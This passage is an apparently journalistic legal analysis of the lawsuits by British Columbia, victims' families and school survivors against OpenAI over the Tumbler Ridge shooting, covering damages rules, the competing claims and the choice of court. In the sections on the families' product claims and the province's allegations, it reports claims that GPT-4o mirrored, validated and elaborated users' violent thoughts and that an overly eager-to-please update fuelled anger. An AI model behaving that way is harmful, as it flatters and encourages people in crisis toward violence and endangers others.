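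The case is less damaging to B.C. than it sounds, because the province is not trying to collect unpaid tax from OpenAI and an American judge could decide its claim without reading any Canadian tax law. The fact that taxpayers funded the province's spending should not matter. OpenAI would have a somewhat better argument if the province relied on its health care statute, because American courts are also reluctant to enforce other countries' penal laws. But the statute is compensatory rather than penal, since it provides for repayment of actual costs.

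Another ruling from the same year, *Service Employees International Union Health and Welfare Fund v. Philip Morris* (2001), is a greater threat to B.C.'s claim. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Ukraine had sued American tobacco companies for the cost of treating their citizens' smoking-related diseases, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that these losses were too remote. The companies had harmed smokers, and the governments had paid more only because the smokers were ill. OpenAI could make the same argument about the cost of hospital care in Tumbler Ridge. The province's best answer is probably that B.C.'s legislature has expressly given it its own right to recover those costs, but that works only if the American judge applies B.C. law.

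### The free public services rule

The most direct obstacle is *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983). Railway tank cars carrying flammable gas had derailed in Flagstaff, Arizona. The city evacuated nearby residents and sued the railway for the cost of its emergency response. The federal appeals court that covers Arizona and California rejected the claim. It held that the public as a whole should pay for protection from fire and other dangers, even when someone's negligence made that protection necessary.

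Part of the court's reasoning was that cities fund police and firefighters through taxes, companies buy insurance on that assumption, and legislatures can change the arrangement. The court applied Arizona law, so its decision doesn't bind a judge applying California or B.C. law. But a California appeals court took a similar approach in *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986), when public authorities tried to make anti-nuclear protesters pay for policing a demonstration.

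The court in the Flagstaff case recognized exceptions that let a government recover its costs if a statute allows recovery, if the government is ending a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety), or if it spent the money to protect its own property. Some judges have also declined to apply the rule to harm from a company's persistent misconduct rather than a single accident. The federal judge overseeing the national opioid litigation took that view in 2018 and let local governments go ahead with their claims.

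B.C. could try to fit its case into that last group by arguing that OpenAI had a continuing practice of not reporting dangerous users. OpenAI would answer that the case concerns one decision about one account. Based on what is publicly known, OpenAI's description better fits the claim that it failed to call the RCMP. Complaints about the chatbot's design sound more like claims about ongoing conduct.

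California also restricts claims for pure economic loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued a gas company over customers they lost when a months-long leak drove thousands of residents away. The state's highest court rejected their claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. The province would therefore face the same problem in California as it would at home.

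### What the province has lost

British Columbia is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman for money to cover a replacement school, mental health care and other effects of the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. The table lists the main losses and the rules that affect each.

| Loss | What helps the province | What hurts it |
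|---|---|---|
| The demolished school | Damage to property is an ordinary basis for a claim | The school board normally holds title, and the building was still standing after the attack |
| The replacement school | The cost is large and easy to document | Limits on economic loss; a new building is worth more than an old one; Ottawa is sharing the cost |
| Police response and investigation | An argument that OpenAI's misconduct was persistent | The free public services rule |
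| Ambulances and medical care | The Health Care Costs Recovery Act | An American court may find the loss too remote |
| Counselling | The same act, when counselling counts as health care for an injury | General support for a grieving town may not count |

The Health Care Costs Recovery Act expressly includes emergency health services for an injured patient, such as ambulances, but does not mention policing. The free public services rule could therefore prevent B.C. from recovering its policing costs. The province normally pays 70% of the cost of RCMP policing in a town as small as Tumbler Ridge.

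The $200 million, the most prominent published figure, is not a measure of the province's loss. The Canadian Press (2026) described it as a joint federal and provincial commitment to a school and a health centre. B.C. cannot claim the federal money, and the shooter did not attack a health centre. The attack may have made a better health centre more urgent, but OpenAI would argue, with some justification, that the town is getting a new public asset.

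The cost of replacing the school is harder to recover. Few people would expect children to go back to classrooms where their friends had died, but the attack did not destroy the building, and OpenAI could argue that the governments chose to replace it. The province would reply that anyone could have foreseen that choice after a massacre at a school. That seems right as a matter of common sense, but courts usually compensate an owner for the value of what was lost, so a judge might award the value of an ageing building rather than the price of a modern one.

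An example with invented numbers shows how much the recoverable amount depends on these rules. Suppose the province spends $76 million: $10 million on ambulances and medical care, $4 million on counselling, $2 million on policing and $60 million on its share of the new school. Suppose also that the old school was worth $25 million and the board's claim for it is part of the case.

If the province proved negligence but could recover only under the Health Care Costs Recovery Act, it would get $10 million, or $14 million if all the counselling qualified. If the court also allowed the value of the old school, the total would rise to $39 million. The province would get nothing if an American court refused to apply the act, found the treatment costs too remote and treated everything else as public spending or economic loss. To get close to $76 million, the province would have to win nearly every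 argument it made, including that OpenAI should pay for a new building.

The cost of rebuilding the school is therefore the most appealing part of the province's claim, but one of the weakest in law. The province's medical costs are smaller but have a much firmer legal basis.

### Why Florida and eight other states have an easier task

American states have also sued OpenAI, but their cases could be a misleading guide to B.C.'s chances. In June the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued the company under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It asked for an order stopping the alleged practices, called ChatGPT "a dangerous public nuisance" and sought to hold Altman personally liable.

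On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced eight more lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that each state sued in its own courts, but that the states coordinated, shared the same lawyers and used long identical passages. They chiefly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, particularly to parents, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Some states add their own claims, including one under Montana's privacy law and a separate count in Iowa's lawsuit about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI has denied Florida's claims. All of these allegations, like B.C.'s, are unproven.

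The states are acting as law enforcers. A Florida statute lets state officials sue companies that deceive consumers in Florida and seek civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida doesn't need to show that it lost money, and the free public services rule doesn't apply to a penalty. It can also prove its case about misleading claims without showing that OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

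B.C. does not have those powers in San Francisco. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, only the state's public prosecutors, such as its attorney general and district attorneys, can seek civil penalties. Anyone else can sue only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and can recover only money in which they had an ownership interest, such as money they paid the company. B.C. could not recover the cost of a new school this way, because that money never went to OpenAI. A public nuisance claim would also be difficult, because a plaintiff other than California's public authorities must show a special injury of its own.

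Under the province's consumer protection legislation, its regulator can ask a B.C. court to stop a business from deceiving consumers. That might be closer to Florida's action than a lawsuit in San Francisco would be, but it would be a poor way to recover the cost of a school.

The difference also affects B.C.'s other goal, a court order changing how OpenAI handles ChatGPT conversations that could lead to violence. Florida's consumer statute expressly lets the state ask for an order against unlawful practices. In federal court, a plaintiff seeking an order about future conduct must show a real and immediate threat of being harmed again, a requirement the US Supreme Court applied strictly in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). B.C. can argue that its residents still use ChatGPT and that another dangerous user could appear at any time. OpenAI can reply that it has already loosened its criteria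 for contacting the police and would now report the account it banned in June 2025.

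## What do the lawsuits allege, and how does the province's differ from the others?

By the time British Columbia sued, people from Tumbler Ridge had filed 37 lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco and one in Vancouver. The plaintiffs all allege much the same thing, that in June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers identified a dangerous user and wanted to call the police, but someone more senior refused. Their losses differ, though, and between March and September their lawyers grew more specific about who refused and why.

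### The Gebala family's claim in Vancouver

Cia Edmonds filed the first lawsuit in B.C. Supreme Court on 9 March for herself and her daughters, Maya Gebala and Dahlia. The shooter had shot Maya, a 12-year-old, three times. Western Standard listed five defendants, all OpenAI entities, including the foundation and the operating company, and did not list Altman.

Edmonds alleged that OpenAI "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning of a mass casualty event" and did not act on it, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. She also said ChatGPT's design risked making users psychologically and socially dependent on it.

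"Specific knowledge" goes well beyond anything OpenAI has acknowledged. In a slightly more careful passage that the Lethbridge Herald (2026) quoted, Edmonds alleged that OpenAI knew of a plan for "a mass casualty event like the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting", which does not necessarily mean it knew that the shooter intended to attack this school.

According to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), Edmonds also alleged that OpenAI's moderators saw an imminent risk of serious harm. Imminence was part of OpenAI's own test for calling the police, so if the moderators did find the risk imminent and credible, the leaders who did not call the police were ignoring the company's rule.

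The main venue soon shifted from Vancouver to the United States. In late April, the families' lawyers said they had started some of the legal action in Canada and then severed it to sue there instead, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. Maya became one of the plaintiffs in San Francisco. It is unclear whether any part of her family's B.C. claim is still active.

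### The families' seven lawsuits

The families filed seven lawsuits in the federal court in San Francisco on 29 April, this time naming Altman as well as OpenAI. Global News reported that the lawsuits concerned five people who died and two who were injured. The Logic reported six dead (five children and an educational assistant) and one survivor, Maya, which is probably right because the shooter killed six people at the school.

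The families mainly accuse OpenAI of negligence, above all for not calling the RCMP. Whether the law required it to call is in dispute. The relatives of people who died bring this as a wrongful-death claim, which lets close family sue for their own losses. Such a claim requires an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective product. In California, it generally cannot lead to punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a plaintiff. The dead person's estate has to bring its own claim to seek those damages.

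Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product. In California, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The plaintiff doesn't always have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Maya's complaint alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT in 2025, to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" instead of challenging them or directing users to real-world help (NPR, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026).

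This claim could survive even if a judge decided that OpenAI had no duty to call the police. But a court would first have to accept that a chatbot counts as a product. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that he rejects the idea because he thinks such lawsuits are really attempts to regulate speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over defects in a chatbot app, but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed. The families' complaint about GPT-4o is hard to classify as one or the other, because the alleged defect is a tendency to write certain things.

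Aiding and abetting is the most serious accusation. The families would have to show that OpenAI knew about the shooter's wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. OpenAI's silence alone may not be enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar accusation against social media companies whose services the Islamic State had used, partly because the companies had mostly stood by. That ruling interpreted a federal terrorism statute, so it would not control a claim under California law, but OpenAI is likely to rely on its reasoning. The families will probably need to show both that ChatGPT actively helped the shooter and that someone at OpenAI knew about the wrongdoing.

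Finally, Global News reported a claim under California's Business and Professions Code, most likely under the Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. That law would mainly help the families get a court order changing how OpenAI operates.

### Why the families say OpenAI kept quiet

The families claim that OpenAI's leaders worried that reporting one user who was planning violence would set a precedent. They would then have to report the others, which would require a dedicated team, and the public would learn how often OpenAI's own staff identified its customers as threats to human life. The complaints call this "a question of corporate survival" for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

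The motive is plausible, but that isn't evidence that anyone acted on it. OpenAI was already referring some users to the police under its policy, so a call about the shooter would not have been its first. The families' argument is stronger if it is about the number of calls, because a lower threshold would have meant many more of them.

The families compare the decision to Ford's choice in the 1970s to keep selling the Pinto after engineers warned about its fuel tank. The comparison is legally useful to them because in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford on the grounds that a jury could conclude the company had knowingly put cost ahead of lives. The jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

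Jay Edelson, the Chicago lawyer who leads the American side of the families' case, said it was hard to imagine asking the jury for less than a billion dollars. An award that large would be difficult to defend on appeal because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, a $1 billion total would require about $100 million in compensation, or around $14 million for each of the seven cases.

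The families argue that OpenAI should have seen the danger because people had allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare three earlier attacks. A man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, a gunman attacked Florida State University that April, and a boy in Finland stabbed three girls at his school in May. All three came before OpenAI reviewed the shooter's account in June. The families would still have to show when OpenAI learned of ChatGPT's role in each attack.

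They also accuse OpenAI of lying when it said it had "banned" the shooter. They say it only deactivates accounts, because a user can register again within minutes. The facts are mostly undisputed, as OpenAI has acknowledged that the shooter opened a second account and that its systems missed it. Calling the word "banned" a lie seems a stretch, but the ease of returning supports the argument that closing the account protected nobody.

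OpenAI responded in April that it had a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist violence and had already strengthened its safeguards. It did not address the families' account of the internal decision in that statement.

### Thirty people who survived

The 2 September lawsuits brought the number of private claims in San Francisco to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs had been inside the school. One is Deidre Rushlow, a Grade 7 teacher, who sent her students to the library with her educational assistant shortly before the shooter killed most of the victims there. A Grade 10 student described hiding in a storage closet with classmates who had armed themselves with kitchen knives, while his teacher spent 45 minutes trying to resuscitate a victim. CFJC Today reported that the plaintiffs also include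 siblings who each feared the other was dead.

The witnesses' legal claims resemble the families', but much of their harm is psychological. In California, a bystander can normally sue over the distress of seeing someone else hurt only if they are a close relative of the victim (*Thing v. La Chusa*, 1989), which would exclude most teachers and classmates. The witnesses have a better argument if they sue over the danger to themselves, since the shooter was firing in the building where they were hiding. They would still need to persuade the judge that OpenAI owed a duty to people at the school.

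The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages, the shooter's ChatGPT history, and OpenAI's internal documents about the decision. Their Canadian lawyer, John Rice, also said they were seeking safety reforms and mandatory reporting for major online platforms. A judge could order changes at OpenAI but not at companies outside the case.

### Did OpenAI's leaders overrule the reviewers?

In April the families blamed OpenAI's leadership in general. The September plaintiffs allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team decided that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team overruled it. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, runs the global affairs team, which handles public relations and dealings with governments. He is not a defendant.

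Rushlow's complaint is less certain than the headlines about it. In the passage Bond quoted, she alleges "on information and belief" that either Lehane or somebody working under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use "on information and belief" for something the plaintiff believes but cannot state from direct knowledge. The allegation also allows for the possibility that Lehane had no personal part in the decision.

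The plaintiffs have a practical reason to target OpenAI's senior leadership. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, a director or a senior manager with real control over policy must have committed, authorized or ratified the misconduct. A bad decision by an ordinary reviewer would not be enough. Showing that Altman approved the decision would meet that requirement, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove malice, oppression or fraud.

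The plaintiffs allege that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation", or that OpenAI accepted that risk to protect its brand, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). A jury would probably punish OpenAI much more severely for accepting the risk than for failing to consider it. Lawyers often plead alternatives like these before they have seen the other side's documents.

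Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the new allegations the same day. He told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that they and the legal department report to him. He also denied that political or public relations factors played a role. In the version of the statement he posted online, which MobileSyrup (2026) quoted, he said that OpenAI leaves the toughest calls to human judgment but sets standards to limit discretion.

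Kwon firmly denied the claims about Lehane and about motive. But in the published parts of his statement, he did not deny that reviewers recommended a referral or that someone above them refused, and he did not say who made the decision or whether Altman knew of it. The investigators report to Kwon, so his department is the obvious place to look for whoever made the decision, and he is defending its work as well as the company's.

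Neither side had made much evidence public when the September suits were filed. The main support for the plaintiffs' version was a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, of a debate among employees. The plaintiffs presented that debate as a recommendation by the safety team. OpenAI's decision would look much worse if an executive reversed the team's formal conclusion than if colleagues disagreed and a manager had to choose.

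The lawyers also appear to have made some of their strongest claims before reading the chat logs. In April, Edelson predicted what people would find "when we see the chats". In September, Rice based his description on "what we understand" the shooter to have discussed. Both may still be right, but their confidence isn't evidence that they are.

Accounts also differ on the wording attributed to OpenAI. MobileSyrup wrote that OpenAI had admitted flagging the account for "gun violence activity and planning", but NPR attributes those words to a complaint. OpenAI's statement to the Associated Press used the phrase "furtherance of violent activities", which doesn't mention guns or a plan. Rice's firm said that the safety team had identified a credible threat of "imminent" gun violence, but the passage Bond quoted from the complaints includes "credible" without "imminent". An attack eight months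 later is hard to call imminent, unless the word covers someone who is ready to act but has not chosen a date.

OpenAI has offered O'Leary's letter, Kwon's statement and a general description of how it reviews accounts, none of which includes a record of the June 2025 discussion. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that he saw "incompetence and greed" in the company's behaviour. He is an informed critic of its culture but had no part in the decision, which was made the following year.

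The allegation that some reviewers wanted to call the police and that more senior people decided against it is fairly credible. It comes from people who appear to have inside knowledge, it fits OpenAI's acknowledgment that it considered a referral, and Kwon did not deny it when he had the chance. The allegation about Lehane is much weaker because the plaintiffs pleaded it on belief and a senior executive has flatly contradicted it.

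OpenAI does not yet have to respond to the allegation in court. A defendant in a federal lawsuit must eventually file an answer that admits or denies each allegation, but a motion to dismiss usually postpones it. OpenAI filed such motions against dozens of the private claims in mid-September. Kwon's denial was made to the press and does not have the legal consequences of a formal answer.

### What the province added

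British Columbia filed its complaint on 21 September. Bot Mutiny published its account on 3 October, and it gives the same filing date as other reports.

Altman is a defendant along with OpenAI, but he would not be personally liable just because he is the chief executive. Broadly, the province would have to show that he took part in the wrongdoing or authorized it. Its complaint alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

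The province cites the whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal for that allegation, according to Bot Mutiny. It seems to have had no better source for the internal discussion than the families did. Repeating the claim in another lawsuit does not corroborate it, because the same unnamed people may be the source for the private complaints, the province's complaint and much of the news coverage.

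The school board's role is less clear. Omid (2026), in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*, reported only that the province was working with the board, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* names only the province as the party suing. The board is therefore probably supporting the case rather than suing, which would weaken any claim for the old school building.

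News coverage describes the province's case as one of negligence. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province wrote, as quoted in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026). It added that OpenAI "assumed the risk" of whatever followed from management's decision to stay silent. However, assuming a risk doesn't by itself make a company liable for what someone else does.

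Besides the missing phone call, the province alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" and claimed to protect minors and the public from the product's known dangers. It calls those protections "inadequate and unenforced". Edmonds alleged that the shooter was 17 during the conversations in the summer of 2025. If so, and if OpenAI knew or should have known the shooter's age, its promises about minors would have applied directly.

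The province also alleges that ChatGPT had a "documented history" of mirroring and validating users in crisis and of producing prohibited content. The general claim has some support. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding it too eager to please, and acknowledged that the update could validate doubts and fuel anger. But the withdrawal came before the reviewers looked at the shooter's account in June, and it doesn't show how ChatGPT answered the shooter.

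These passages would fit a claim about a defective product or misleading marketing, though the province could also use them just to show that OpenAI was careless. They may help the province avoid the free public services rule by making OpenAI's conduct look persistent.

The province wants money for its costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The September plaintiffs are seeking similar reforms. In its brief public response to the province's suit, OpenAI neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

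### How the cases fit together

| | Families, April | Witnesses, September | Province, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Relatives of people killed at the school, and Maya Gebala | Thirty students, teachers and other staff, including a principal | The B.C. government, working with the school board |
| Harm | Deaths and severe injury | Mainly trauma | Public spending, including on a new school |
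| Claims | Negligence, wrongful death, defective product, aiding and abetting, California business law | Similar, apart from wrongful death | Negligence, with allegations about safety promises and the chatbot's behaviour |
| Remedy | Damages, possibly $1 billion or more | Compensation, punitive damages, safety reforms | Damages for recovery costs, and an order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations |

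Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is handling the Tumbler Ridge litigation in San Francisco. Sharma described the province's suit as "running parallel", which refers to how the lawyers intend to work but has no particular meaning in court procedure.

The court's local rules let one judge take several cases about substantially the same event when separate judges would duplicate work or risk conflicting rulings. Related cases remain separate lawsuits, each with its own complaint and judgment. A judge can also consolidate cases, for example to hold a joint hearing or trial on a shared question. The families have asked for jury trials, which their lawyers expected to begin in 2027.

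The biggest factual question the 38 cases share is what happened inside OpenAI in June 2025. With one judge in charge, the reviewers could testify once for all the plaintiffs, and OpenAI could hand over one set of records. Damages would still need separate evidence, because the cost of a school has little to do with what a bereaved parent or a traumatized teacher has lost. The province could also lose on grounds that don't affect the families, such as limits on recovering public spending.

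## Should the case be heard in California or in British Columbia?

OpenAI has asked Judge Corley to dismiss the families' and witnesses' lawsuits so that they have to sue in British Columbia instead. The company relies on *forum non conveniens*, a rule that lets a court decline a case it could hear because a court elsewhere is clearly more suitable. Judge Corley had not ruled by early December 2026, and no hearing date had appeared in news coverage.

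OpenAI has a reasonable argument for B.C., because the attack, the victims and the police were all there. But the lawsuits are mainly about what OpenAI's staff did, apparently in California, and the B.C. government has weakened the company's argument by suing in California too. OpenAI's motions to move the cases seem more likely to fail than to succeed. A move might harm the injured victims' claims less than the headlines suggest, but it could remove almost everything that parents whose children died are suing for.

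### The motions and the reply

OpenAI was already arguing that the lawsuits belonged in Canada on 2 September, the day the thirty witnesses sued, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of similar motions the company had filed by 18 September. OpenAI said the shooting "implicates British Columbian institutions", including the police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. It also said the witnesses and records were in B.C., where a California court could not compel people to testify. In its view, B.C.'s interest in the tragedy "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies" based there.

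The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November, McIntyre reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). They said that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account was based in California, and that B.C.'s wrongful-death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs. Corley ordered them to file their briefs publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

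The September motions could not have covered the province, which had not yet sued. No forum motion against the province has come to light since, and McIntyre attributes the November reply only to the individual plaintiffs. OpenAI does want the province's case dismissed, but on the ground that it had no duty to warn. It makes that argument in a separate motion of 18 November, which covers all 41 lawsuits.

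McIntyre lists the local school district among the plaintiffs in those 41 cases, so the school board appears to be suing alongside the province, not just supporting it as the September coverage suggested. That would help with any claim for the old school building, because the board would normally own it.

### How American courts decide

The modern test comes from *Gulf Oil v. Gilbert* (1947). A Virginia warehouse owner sued Gulf Oil in a New York court, claiming that a careless gasoline delivery had burned down his warehouse. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal because almost everything relevant to the fire was in Virginia. It told judges to weigh the private interests of the parties, such as access to witnesses and documents, against public interests, such as the burden on jurors with no connection to the dispute. But it said judges should rarely disturb a plaintiff's choice of court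 unless the balance strongly favours the defendant.

In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court made the rule harder on foreign plaintiffs. A small plane had crashed in Scotland, killing the pilot and five passengers. The representative of the passengers' estates sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, and admitted choosing to sue there because American law was more generous. The Court allowed the case to be dismissed. It reasoned that a judge can assume plaintiffs who sue at home chose a convenient court, but that this assumption is weaker when they come from abroad. It also held that less favourable law in the other country should not normally carry much weight, unless the remedy there is so poor that it amounts to no remedy.

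Corley must follow the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. That court requires the defendant to show that another court is available and adequate, and that the private and public interests together favour dismissal. Two of its decisions support different outcomes here.

OpenAI's best precedent is probably *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), in which New Zealanders sued American manufacturers in Arizona over a plane crash in New Zealand. New Zealand's no-fault compensation scheme prevented them from bringing an ordinary injury lawsuit at home. The Ninth Circuit still found New Zealand an adequate alternative forum. It stressed that the manufacturers could take their own evidence there, while an American judge could not order much of the New Zealand evidence to be brought to Arizona.

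The families can cite *Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa* (2000). Young baseball players from the Dominican Republic had sued the San Francisco Giants over alleged abuse by one of the team's scouts there. A judge in San Francisco dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal. It said of foreign plaintiffs' choice of court that "less deference is not the same thing as no deference", and pointed out that the players had sued the team in its home city.

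B.C. will almost certainly count as an adequate forum. Its courts are independent, Maya Gebala's family filed a claim there in March, and after *Lueck* a low damages award is unlikely to disqualify it. The families' point about funeral costs explains why they care so much about where the case is heard, but it is one of their weaker legal arguments.

### Witnesses and documents

The most useful court is the one that can obtain the evidence the parties will fight over. Few people will dispute how the victims died or how badly the survivors were hurt, but the plaintiffs need to prove what OpenAI's reviewers saw, what they recommended and who refused. In one complaint quoted by Michigan Public (2026), they also accuse the company of "deliberate design choices", and most of the engineers who made those choices are probably in California.

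OpenAI could promise to bring its current employees to Vancouver, but not its former ones, who may include the reviewers who reportedly wanted to call the police. A federal court in San Francisco can order former employees who live nearby to testify at trial, but a B.C. judge would need help from an American court to question them.

OpenAI has the reverse problem. It will want to argue that a call to the police would have changed nothing, so it needs evidence from RCMP officers and from people who dealt with the shooter. A California subpoena could not compel them to testify. Corley could formally request their testimony through the B.C. courts, but that is slower and less certain than an order. This difficulty is OpenAI's strongest point and the one closest to *Lueck*.

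OpenAI's argument that it needs a B.C. court to get evidence is weaker than it was in September. The province and the school board are now plaintiffs, so they have to hand over relevant documents and make their own officials available. OpenAI may still need a B.C. court to get evidence from the RCMP, which is a federal force and is not suing.

The location of paper records hardly matters any more. The B.C. entities have already attached the complete chat logs to their complaint, according to Bot Mutiny. Under *Gilbert*, courts also consider whether the jury may need to see the scene, but workers began demolishing the school in the summer.

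OpenAI claims that evidence is easier to compel in B.C., but in October the province's privacy commissioner said that the company had gone to the B.C. Supreme Court to challenge an order to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI is entitled to do that, and a privacy investigation has different rules from a lawsuit. But the families could reasonably ask for a firm promise about documents before their case moves to the same court.

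Witnesses' travel doesn't favor either location much, because a trial in Vancouver would also take them far from home. For a trial nearer Tumbler Ridge, it would be hard to find an impartial jury, because the people on the jury list would probably know some of the victims or have followed the case closely.

### Does B.C.'s own choice of court settle the matter?

B.C. has the greater public interest in the attack, because its people died, its agencies dealt with the shooter, and its taxpayers are paying for the aftermath. California's interest is narrower, but it does have a stake in how companies based there behave. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), the Ninth Circuit revived a case by Peruvian villagers over oil pollution in the Amazon, partly because the lower court had undervalued that interest.

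OpenAI appeared to argue out of respect for B.C. According to MLex's summary of its motion, OpenAI said the lawsuits "will overlap with Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions". That argument became harder to make when B.C.'s Attorney General, whose ministry runs the province's courthouses, decided to sue in San Francisco.

Corley has already been unimpressed when OpenAI invoked B.C.'s interests over the province's objection. The company cited B.C.'s privacy law as a reason to seal the chat logs, but she noted in her 3 December order that no B.C. government body had asked for sealing and that the province opposed it, according to Bot Mutiny. That was a different legal question, but she could reason the same way about the forum.

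A government's preference does not bind an American court, however, and in the most famous precedent the court rejected a government's choice. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India's government took over the victims' claims and sued the company in New York in 1985. India argued that its own courts were not equipped for the case. The judge dismissed it the next year so that it could be heard in India, and an appeals court largely upheld the decision.

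The facts in Bhopal favored the defendant more than they favor OpenAI. An Indian subsidiary had run the plant, so most of the people and records that could explain the leak were in India. In this case, the equivalent people and records are at OpenAI. India had also sued in the United States because it doubted its own courts, a reason an American judge could tactfully reject. Sharma's stated reason for suing there was that OpenAI had made its decision there.

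American law normally protects foreign governments from being sued, but by bringing this case the province also lost that protection against counterclaims arising from the same events. OpenAI can now argue in San Francisco that B.C.'s own agencies share the blame. In *Piper*, by contrast, the manufacturers' difficulty in bringing Scottish parties into the American case was one reason to send it to Scotland.

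If Corley dismissed only the private suits, the province's case would stay with her, and OpenAI's staff might have to give the same evidence in two countries. That would work against the forum rule's purpose, which is convenience. OpenAI could avoid this by filing a forum motion against the province as well.

OpenAI has recently taken the opposite side of this argument in Canada. When a group of Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario for training ChatGPT on their articles, the company said the case belonged in the United States because the alleged infringement had not happened in Canada (Osman, 2025). The Ontario Court of Appeal rejected OpenAI's challenge on 13 November, according to *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

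The two positions can both be correct, because the right court depends on the facts of each case. But OpenAI suggested in Ontario that a dispute belongs where the company acted. By that reasoning, a dispute about its failure to call the RCMP belongs in San Francisco.

### A California court could still apply B.C. law

If the case stayed in California, the court would not necessarily apply California law. In a case like this one, a federal judge uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where the court sits. Under California's rules, the judge considers whether California and British Columbia law differ on a particular issue, and if so, whether each place has a real interest in applying its own law. If both places do, the judge applies the law of the place whose interests would be harmed more if its law were not applied.

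The judge decides which law applies issue by issue. She could apply California law to whether OpenAI had to call the police and B.C. law to how much a parent can recover.

*Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) gives the families a strong argument on damages. A Mexican man had died in a car accident in California, and the law of his home state in Mexico limited his family's claim to less than US$2,000. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the limit. It reasoned that such limits exist to protect local defendants from ruinous awards, and Mexico had no reason to protect these defendants, who were Californians. The families can argue that the same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which is not a B.C. company.

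But the accident in *Hurtado* happened in California. OpenAI can rely on *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), in which a man sued over his exposure to asbestos decades earlier in Oklahoma. The same court applied an Oklahoma law that barred his claim, even though the defendant came from outside Oklahoma. It said a state has an interest in setting the terms of liability for any company that does business there. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in B.C., so it could argue that B.C. has the same interest.

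It is easier to predict which law a B.C. court would apply. Canadian courts normally apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which is usually the place of the injury when a careless act in one country injures someone in another. B.C. law would therefore probably govern most of the case if it moved to British Columbia.

OpenAI's two sets of motions are in tension on this point. It told Corley that B.C. judges are best placed to handle "issues of British Columbia law". Two months later, in the motion about its duty, it argued that neither it nor ChatGPT was a licensed psychotherapist "under California law", as McIntyre reported. It also claimed protection under the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US constitution, which a B.C. court would not apply. These arguments make it harder for OpenAI to claim that the case depends mainly on Canadian law, although defendants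 often argue in the alternative.

### What a move would cost the plaintiffs

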